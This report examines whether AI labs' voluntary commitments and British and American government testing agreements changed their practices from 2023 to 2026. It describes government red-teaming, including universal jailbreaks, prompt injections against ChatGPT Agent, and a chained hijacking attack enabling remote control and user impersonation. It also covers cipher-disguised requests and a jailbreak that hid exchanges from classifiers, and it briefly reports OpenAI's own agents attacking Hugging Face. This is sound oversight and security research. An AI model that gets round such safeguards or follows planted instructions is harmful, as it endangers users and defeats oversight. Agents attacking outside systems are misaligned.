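The published paper gives two figures for the companies' overall score on securing model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the lower one fits the individual company scores. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none got the full three points, so the other five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or 20.8%. In the preprint's table, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have two points each, and Amazon and Google have one each, for a total of 8 points, or 16.7%.

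The high score for watermarks is misleading. Many companies got full marks because they had no audio or image models to watermark. Inflection got full marks, but told the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, in January 2025 that it had no formal watermarking system. The four watermark indicators are worth 13.3 percentage points of the total. Apple made audio or image models, scored zero on watermarks and got 13.3% overall, so it would have doubled its total if it had made no such models. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average watermark score was still 83.9%, and six of those eight sat on the steering committee of a body that sets standards for marking where content comes from.

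Companies earned points for information sharing through arrangements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they signed memoranda with the institute in 2024. The government created the institute after 15 of the 16 companies had signed the White House commitments, so for those 15 the points reflect something they began doing afterward. But the commitments required neither the consortium nor the memoranda, and the companies might have agreed to both anyway.

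Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with a company's claim to have kept a promise. Meta counted its public reports on its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what a company published. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

### Why the scores can't show a change

Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so OpenAI could have improved greatly after July 2023 to reach its 83.3%, or it could already have been at about that level. The search made it harder to tell, because Wang and colleagues asked Perplexity what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first signing. A company could therefore earn a point for something it was doing before it promised anything. Their sources also include a 2022 Meta post about AI and the climate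 crisis.

There was also no comparison group, because all 16 companies had signed. Comparing the July group with the September group doesn't help much, since they signed less than two months apart. The July group scored higher, but Wang and colleagues thought its extra time to publish documents was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both groups had had more than 15 months. They suggested that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

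Inflection's score supports their suspicion. It signed in July, on the same day as OpenAI and Google, but scored only 36.7%, the same as Palantir and Stability AI, which signed in September. The other six July signers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, averaged 74.4%. Signing early seems to have mattered less than being a large company at or near the front of the field, although the evidence for this is one exception among seven companies.

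Palantir scored low for a different reason. It told the Brennan Center that most of the commitments were meant for companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and that it was not one of them. It had a bug bounty programme but had started it in 2019, four years before signing, so a point for it would have rewarded a practice that the commitments did not cause.

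The other problem is that companies got no credit for work they didn't disclose. Only the sixth commitment promised publication, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and scored zero on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. They still thought it fair to judge companies by what they published, since the pledge was public and each indicator on weights was met by at least one company's public documents.

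The letters to the Brennan Center suggest how much this rule could hide. The correspondence, which begins with Amazon's letter (Schrantz, 2025), includes a reply from Inflection, which had scored zero on weight security. Inflection wrote that it encrypted its weights and let only authorised staff with additional background checks handle them. If that was true at the end of 2024, the zero reflected what Inflection had published rather than what it did. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the claim, so the letter cannot establish that Inflection deserved a higher score.

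The same letter also supports Inflection's score of zero on red-teaming in the preprint. Inflection described internal tests to the Brennan Center, but wrote that it was still "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in testing its models. It had promised to involve such teams eighteen months earlier. Inflection was in effect admitting that it had not yet kept part of its first commitment, and this is stronger evidence than a missing document because the company had every reason to present itself well.

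Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and be verifiable by outsiders. For example, they proposed that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they had done about each promise, partly to show whether the companies had changed what they did "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments". They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and matches each one to the company's actions. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to check, but readers would also need to know when each action began and whether the company had already planned it.

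### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone". They were the companies' own promises rather than part of the order, so Trump could not revoke them. On 28 January, eight days after Trump took office, Schrantz wrote that Amazon was still investing in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments".

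The commitments have no fixed end date. The companies intended them to stay in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The Biden administration had called them a bridge to government action, and meant to follow them with an executive order and new legislation. Trump later revoked the order, and Congress had not passed a law to replace the commitments.

The change of government ended what little supervision there was. When the Biden administration announced the commitments, it said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". There was no other arrangement for following up, and the next administration had not asked for these promises. The White House pages describing them are now in an archive that nobody updates.

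The scores are also out of date. They cover what companies had published by the end of 2024 about flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced. Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores with their reasons and the search scripts, so another team could score the same companies again on the same 30 indicators. This would show which companies' scores had changed since 2024, but not what the companies were doing before July 2023. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers each year on 100 indicators, already allows comparisons between years, but it measures how much companies disclose and was not designed to test these promises.

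## British access to unreleased models since 2023

In May 2023, two months before the first companies signed the White House commitments, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. He got each to agree to let the British government test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). No other government had such an understanding with the leading labs.

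The labs signed published agreements with Britain only from 2025 onwards, so each text can be compared with what the lab was already doing. The starting point is also clearer than it was for the White House commitments. TIME reported that until Britain began its tests, this kind of testing had been possible only inside the companies, so government access started from zero.

### What the labs agreed to at Bletchley

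In June 2023 Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three labs would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His officials had negotiated that wording with the labs but had not settled what access would mean in practice. They asked for the models' weights. The labs refused, because other governments could then have demanded the same. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

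They also worried that if the tests ran on a lab's own computers, its staff could watch and then adjust the model to pass. As a compromise, the labs would keep no logs of the tests, and individual testers would not have to identify themselves.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models.

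The chair's statement from the session, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), contains much less. It lists ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, that "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests and acknowledged the need to assess new models rigorously before and after deployment. None of the companies promised in the statement to give anyone a model, and the statement doesn't set a deadline or describe the access testers would get.

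The statement also gave Britain a weak claim on American models. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". They added that this did not affect other governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory. But most of the companies at the session were American. Meta made a similar argument within six months, and the White House did so within three years.

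### The missing models of spring 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Only London-based Google DeepMind had shared them. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without leaving time for British tests.

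Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should only have to comply with American regulations. Others at the labs mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and delaying launches.

Some of the newsletter's readers doubted that the labs had broken a promise, because the Bletchley session produced no specific commitments. Others thought there must have been a verbal agreement, because none of the labs denied it when Politico asked. TIME later reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to early access in Downing Street, which supports the second view for those two labs. The case against Meta is weaker because TIME does not place its chief executive at that meeting, so the only evidence is Sunak's speech and the loose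 statement from Bletchley.

About a year after the meeting, then, only one of the three labs had done what it had agreed to do.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic changed course within a few months. The company reported in its June 2024 launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that the British institute had tested the model before deployment and shared the results with the American institute. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move and understood that the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

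The access may have been shallow. Anthropic's model card, a short technical document about the model, described the version that the institute tested as "near-final". It also described the techniques for getting the model to answer instead of refusing as internal to Anthropic. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, noted this and inferred that the institute had not had those techniques. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on what Anthropic left out. If it is correct, refusals could have hidden dangerous abilities from the testers.

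It is unclear why Anthropic changed its mind. The press reports may have embarrassed it. By then the institute had also hired more researchers and signed its agreement with the American institute. But Anthropic had no published agreement of its own with Britain, so a formal agreement was probably not the reason. If anything, the informal test helped prepare the formal agreement that Anthropic signed with the American institute that August. Clark wrote at the time that the work would build on the British test, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

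TIME reported that the British institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three of the most advanced before their launch. These included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The three labs from the Downing Street meeting had therefore each provided at least one model before release.

### The written agreements

| Lab | Testing before release that came first | Published agreement | Effect when signed |
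|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | February 2025 | Formalised |
| OpenAI | o1 (2024); safeguards (from May 2025) | July 2025 | Formalised |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra; Gemini 3 (2025) | December 2025 | Formalised, for a fixed term |
| Microsoft | None known | May 2026 | Probably expanded |

Anthropic's memorandum was mostly about public services rather than access to unreleased models. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) described it as a deal to help transform those services, and reported that the government was separately changing its approach to AI safety. By the time of the memorandum, Anthropic had already given the institute two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, the second for a joint US-UK test that NIST has described.

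The OpenAI memorandum accurately referred to an "existing partnership" with the institute. The institute had tested o1 the year before and had spent the previous two months attacking the safeguards of unreleased OpenAI products. A clause allowing the parties to do more adds little, since they could have done more without it.

Google DeepMind's memorandum promises "priority technical access", which is close to the wording Sunak announced in June 2023. The company had already supplied Gemini 3, which it released in November 2025, the month before the signing. The memorandum adds a 36-month term, which does not change the number of models or the timing and depth of access, but could make it harder for the company to stop providing access.

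Outsiders cannot easily check whether the labs keep to these texts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written question to the government republished by Parallel Parliament, mentions the early access to Gemini 3. The question was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested.

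Microsoft's agreement is the most likely to have expanded the testing. In May 2026, Rozen and Soni of Reuters cited a Microsoft statement that it had signed an agreement with the British institute similar to its new American one. According to Hersey, the institute had received nothing from Microsoft by June 2024, although Microsoft had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing. But a new agreement adds to the testing only when the company hands over a model, and Microsoft may have quietly started doing so before it signed.

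The number of models tested doesn't suggest that the memoranda caused a jump, since the pace seems to have changed little in the year when Anthropic and OpenAI signed them. The institute tested 16 models in roughly its first year. By October 2025 it had tested over 30, according to another of Narayan's answers, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But these totals combine tests before and after release, and they don't measure how deep the tests went, which changed the most.

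### What the testing changed at OpenAI

In May 2025 the institute began trying to break the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the main account of this work.

One of the products was ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It has several layers of protection. The model refuses dangerous requests, separate monitoring models check the conversation for dangerous content that gets past it, and OpenAI can ban a user who is repeatedly flagged. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of forbidden questions instead of one.

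OpenAI gave the testers:

- prototypes of its safeguards that it had not made public;
- versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the monitoring models.

OpenAI also switched off some protections, including account bans, so that the testers could attack one layer at a time. A real attacker would not have had any of this help. OpenAI said the help let the testers find faults that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding.

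The testers worked in rounds, attacking a prototype and then attacking it again after OpenAI had strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to make engineering changes to its products, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to further train its classifiers, the models that sort dangerous text from harmless text. The institute also found that faults in the product's configuration let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI reported fixing these faults, but didn't say in its account how many of the reports led to a fix.

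VentureBeat reported that the institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent over four rounds of testing, and that OpenAI patched all seven before launch. However, another passage in the same article appears to credit the seven attacks to a separate team of 16 researchers.

OpenAI reported that, in the institute's view, the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the work, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught a malicious user who tried it.

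This is the best evidence that British access changed what a lab did, because it links a tester's findings to particular repairs within a known period. However, most of it comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work well. OpenAI also had its own reasons to strengthen these safeguards. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company chose as a precaution to treat the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and its safety framework required adequate safeguards for such a product. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and some of those testers might have found the same faults.

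Little of the credit belongs to the July memorandum, because the testing began in May, two months before the signing, and ChatGPT Agent came out in July. Talks on the memorandum may have been under way in May, and OpenAI presumably wanted some confidential terms in place before it shared its prototypes. But the public record suggests that the memorandum described an existing working relationship. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic reported voluntary work of its own with the British and American testers that autumn.

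### Washington asks to go first

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

American policy was already moving against such access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that the executive order issued that month provided for a voluntary American preview of the most powerful models before any other "trusted partner" received them. Business Standard reported that at one point in 2026 the American government also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

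Then, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Anthropic had also released Claude 3 without British tests in 2024, although Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called the Mythos 5.1 release the first time the company had bypassed the British testers.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Kelly reported. Both labs had memoranda with Britain, but only OpenAI shared its new model, so having a memorandum does not explain the difference.

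Later that month, Politico reported an explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for American testers to go first. According to Mint, a senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the institute's early testing of GPT-6 Astra is hard to explain unless American testers had already finished with the model.

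The request was about who tested the models first, and in principle Britain could still test them afterwards. But testers often get only about a week before a launch, and if they have to wait for someone else to finish, they may get the model no earlier than the public does. Kelly linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the labs released on 22 September.

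In its official reply, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request. It said that the institute "continues to work closely with the US government" and with the labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. OpenAI declined to comment.

The request was also hard to reconcile with an agreement between the two countries. In April 2024 the British and American institutes had agreed to share access to models, according to the AI Security Institute.

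### Access since October 2026

The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, which he attributed to "the conversations we've had", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

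In December the institute published its tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network the institute had built with strong defences. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so it again had deeper access than an ordinary customer. It is less clear how early it got them. The results also don't show what Anthropic has shared since October. The institute plans to test other companies' models too, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

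These tests suggest how much even a short loss of access could cost. With nothing newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute might have concluded that such a network was safe from AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it at a typical cost of $168 per run. (The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its configuration made the attack easier, so real companies may be harder to break into.)

### How much a signature protects

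British access to unreleased models broke down in early 2024 because the labs found early testing inconvenient, and again in September 2026 because the White House reportedly asked them to withhold access.

A memorandum might stop a lab from skipping the tests for its own convenience. Nobody knows whether it would, because there has been no clear case since 2025 in which a lab that had signed one wanted to do that.

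The memoranda offered little protection against pressure from the White House, which they didn't bind. Anthropic also had good reason to comply with a request from a government that had already stopped it from releasing models to foreigners. British access returned after ministers lobbied Washington. Google DeepMind's 36-month agreement has not faced the same pressure, since the reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

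A British law might secure access to unreleased models more reliably than an agreement. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel labs to provide models for testing and set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). If the regulator could keep untested models off the British market, a lab that withheld a model from testing at Washington's request would lose its British customers. This would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had offered it only to American organisations and there was no British release to block.

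## The 2024 American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Britain tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before it published an agreement with either, but in the United States the agreements came first. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) announced memoranda with both labs on 29 August 2024, and by the end of the year it had tested an unreleased model from each. In 2025 both labs described faults that government testers had found and what the labs had done about them. These memoranda are therefore the best case for comparing what a lab did before and after it signed.

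### What the memoranda promised

According to NIST, each memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. It also provided for joint research with the lab on measuring the models' capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, but NIST didn't mention any duty for the labs to act on them. TechRepublic described the memoranda as not legally binding.

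Neither memorandum seems to be public. NIST's summary covers "major new models" without defining "major", so outsiders can't tell whether a lab could withhold a cheaper version of its flagship and still comply. The summary describes access before release but gives no number of days. It also doesn't specify whether testers would get models with reduced safeguards, or what a lab would have to do about a serious fault. Without the texts, outsiders can't compare what the labs promised with what they delivered. For example, a lab that gave testers deeper access in 2025 may have exceeded its promise or only begun to meet it.

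The labs and the centre have since replaced these texts with "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A current lawsuit is unlikely to make the originals public, because the Protect Democracy Project did not ask for the 2024 memoranda in its records request to the Commerce Department. The group asked for the text of the 2026 testing framework, the companies taking part and the legal basis, according to the copy of the request attached to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a statement to a federal court.

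### What outsiders tested before August 2024

OpenAI had used outside testers since at least GPT-4. They had up to six months with that model, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, summarising a Financial Times report, and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. But in 2024 OpenAI reportedly gave its safety team little time to test GPT-4o, and sent out invitations to the launch party before the team had run its tests.

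But government testing of OpenAI's models before release probably began only after the company signed the memorandum. By June 2024 the British institute had reportedly received no unreleased models from OpenAI, and US AISI was only a few months old.

Anthropic had already taken this step with Britain. FedScoop noted when the memoranda came out that US AISI had seen the British results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's memorandum gave US AISI a model to test for itself, which was a smaller change than the one at OpenAI.

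Both labs were also unusually friendly to government testing. They had joined US AISI's consortium in February 2024, and in 2023 Anthropic had publicly called for $15 million in extra funding for NIST, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic probably wanted the tests, since it had supported more funding for its future tester. This selection effect makes it more likely that Anthropic would have handed over its next model without a memorandum.

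### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings. Staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks and corrected any prompts or software that might have limited the model's performance. Then they ran the full set and gave their findings to the lab before the release.

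Neither institute published how many days it had to test the models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* mentions only a "limited period", and the account of o1 uses the same words. If the Americans got access only after the memoranda, they had less than eight weeks with the upgraded Sonnet and at most fourteen weeks with o1, and probably much less.

The tests covered hacking, biology, and writing software, including software that improves other AI models. The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards. The table compares each model with the best older model that the institutes ran alongside it. The figures for o1 come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, except for one that the institutes reported in two versions.

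| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

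Many of the differences are small. The gap between Sonnet's 32.5% and 35% on the American hacking challenges is one challenge out of 40. The 45% for o1 counts every challenge the model solved at least once in ten attempts. The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also gives the average over all attempts, which was 35% for o1 and 30% for the best older model. The report lists o1 at 46% on the British apprentice-level tasks, the same as the best older model, but NIST's web page lists o1 at 36%.

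The results for the two models are not comparable. The upgraded Sonnet was one of the older models included in the o1 tests, but the best older model scored only 49% at improving a machine-learning model, eight points below Sonnet's score a month earlier. The institute had either left Sonnet out of the machine-learning comparison or changed the test.

In biology, US AISI gave the models multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. On its own, Sonnet scored well below human experts in almost every category, but with bioinformatics tools it scored higher than they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its own biology findings.

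The institutes tested an unfinished version of o1. It had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers wrote software to help it recover from errors. A better version might have scored higher. The version they tested also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, which may be why the institutes did not test its safeguards.

Publicly available jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers could routinely get past the safeguards too. Anthropic released the model despite these results, but it was not overruling the testers. NIST pointed out that other models had the same weakness, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their technical report on Sonnet against treating any of the results as a sign that the model was or was not fit for release.

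The institutes also found no danger in either lab's model that might have justified a delay, so the tests can't show whether a worse result would have stopped a launch. NIST reported that o1 performed about as well as the older models, apart from some additional ability in cryptography.

### Did the labs need a memorandum?

The joint tests allow a rough comparison between the American institute, which had signed a memorandum with each lab, and the British institute, which had not yet published one with either. Both tested the same models before release, which suggests that access did not require a signed agreement.

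This comparison has two problems. The labs may have admitted the British testers partly because the American memoranda had already settled the terms of a joint test. Britain may also have had unpublished agreements of its own. According to the technical report on Sonnet, both institutes planned more tests after release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies".

Anthropic has also worked with parts of the American government outside its memorandum with US AISI. It credited the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, with helping build safeguards against nuclear misuse, and recommended the partnership as a model for other areas of national security.

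The memoranda may have done more to bring in experts than to secure access to the models. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. A private tester could not easily have assembled that group. A lab's lawyers would presumably also want written terms before staff from several agencies examined an unreleased product.

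### Government testing in the labs' own documents

The labs acknowledged the tests but gave few details. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) says the two institutes tested a version of the model, but that their evaluations are "not included in this report". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* says both institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet, and mentions a separate assessment by METR. NIST published the institutes' results four weeks after Anthropic's release and 13 days after OpenAI's.

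In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported that several cybersecurity organisations had attacked the product with prompt injections. An attacker using this method plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user. OpenAI did not name the organisations in its account of that work, and it withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments more generally as a way to confirm the company's own safety claims.

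In July 2026 Anthropic still listed the American and British centres among its outside evaluators, along with METR. The list doesn't show which models each one tested. Anthropic also linked its outside testing to several public pledges, including a G7 code of conduct and the commitments companies made in Seoul, but not to the memoranda. At least four sets of promises now cover roughly the same work, so it is hard to attribute the work to any one of them.

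### The ChatGPT Agent fix

US AISI had become CAISI by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. For about a year, the centre had measured how well OpenAI's models could do dangerous things such as hacking. OpenAI reported that they had recently expanded their work together to include product security, and that CAISI tried to break into ChatGPT Agent in July.

Its staff got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws, using the agent itself to help. At first they thought other protections in the product would stop an attacker from using the flaws. After more analysis, they got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent.

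The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances it would have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is the clearest case of American testing that changed a product. OpenAI described a specific fault, said who found it and said how long the repair took. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the centre's research led to "concrete security improvements". But NIST left the details to the labs' own posts, so OpenAI remains the main source for what happened.

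It is harder to credit the memorandum, because CAISI attacked a product that customers were already using, and OpenAI had a bounty programme for people who reported faults. An independent researcher might have found the same flaws without an agreement. But several cybersecurity organisations had already tested the product's defences against hijacking, and they had presumably missed the two flaws, since OpenAI called them novel. CAISI's staff also had early access and, according to OpenAI, an unusual mix of expertise in cybersecurity and AI. The memorandum probably helped OpenAI learn about the flaws sooner, but OpenAI might eventually have learned of them without it.

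The case also shows a limit of testing before release. CAISI had early access, but OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI found the flaws only once the product was public. The 2024 memoranda covered the periods before and after release. An agreement that ended on launch day would have given CAISI less reason to keep looking for flaws.

### What Anthropic changed in its classifiers

Anthropic published its account of the testing on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. The account concerns Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American and British testers attacked several versions of the system on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 before Anthropic released those models, and continued afterwards.

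| What the testers found | What Anthropic reported doing |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that got past early classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the usual detection methods | Restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack |
| Harmful requests disguised with ciphers and similar tricks | Improved its detection of disguised content |
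| Jailbreaks designed around Anthropic's own defences | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| An automated method for turning a weak jailbreak into a strong one | Was using the resulting jailbreak to improve its safeguards |

The restructuring is the most significant of these changes. Patching the single jailbreak would have taken less work, but Anthropic decided that the design was at fault. A company seeking only good publicity would have had little reason to do the extra work.

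Anthropic let the testers attack versions of a model with no protection, partial protection and full protection. It gave them documents describing the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and they could see the classifiers' scores as they tested. They were in touch with Anthropic's engineers every day during critical phases. Anthropic did not list the model's weights among what it shared, so the testers may have seen much more of the safeguards than of the model itself.

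Anthropic's account lacks details that OpenAI's includes. Anthropic did not give dates for the individual repairs or figures for how often the attacks worked before and after them. It also credited the American and British testers jointly, so outsiders cannot tell which of them found the flaw that led to the restructuring, or how much of the credit the British institute deserves.

Anthropic would almost certainly have built strong safeguards without either government's involvement. Since September 2023 its own safety policy had committed it to add protections as its models became more dangerous, and it also pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in its classifiers. The government testers prompted particular corrections, and perhaps led Anthropic to make them earlier.

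### Repairs, procedures and releases

The evidence that labs repaired products is good, but it would be stronger if CAISI had published its own technical account of the flaws, as it did for the 2024 tests.

There is also some evidence that the labs changed their procedures. Anthropic wrote that its work with the two governments began as consultations and grew into a partnership in which testers had access at various stages of a model's development. It described the classifier tests as part of its agreements with the two centres, which links them to the memoranda. At OpenAI the work grew from measuring models to attacking products. Both labs therefore deepened the testing gradually, over about a year after they signed, and neither announced a new agreement text at the time. The memoranda may have allowed for this growth from the start, or the engineers on both sides may have come to trust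 each other.

These procedures also continued after a change of government. In 2024, NIST described the memoranda as building on President Biden's executive order and the White House commitments. President Trump revoked that order, but the deepest testing took place in 2025, under his administration.

No public evidence shows that a lab delayed or cancelled a release because of a test under the memoranda. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic cut off users worldwide within 90 minutes, and the department withdrew its controls on 30 June, according to El-Mallawany. The memorandum gave the department no such power, even if a government test had prompted the order.

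In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the training of its new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to an incident in which the company's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and to early signs that its Astra model might cross a danger threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had written that framework itself, so the pause looks more like a lab applying its own rules than a result of the memorandum.

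A test could also have influenced a release without anyone outside knowing. A lab that learns of a fault a week before launch may postpone the release, and neither the lab nor CAISI would have to announce it. Because the testers share their findings privately, the lack of a known delay is only weak evidence that none occurred.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

While government testers were getting deeper access, OpenAI was reportedly giving its testers less time. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the report drew on eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers. Some testers were likely to have less than a week with o3, which OpenAI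 was about to release, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. One person who knew the work told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model that the company keeps developing before release. The institutes had a similar problem with o1, because the version they tested did not have all its protections.

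OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

Automation is reasonable for some tests, since a computer can put thousands of multiple-choice questions to a model overnight. It helps less with work that depends on people having ideas. The CAISI team first concluded that the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless, and found the attack only after further analysis. But the team still worked quickly. If it did all its work in July, as OpenAI's account suggests, it had the released product for two weeks at most.

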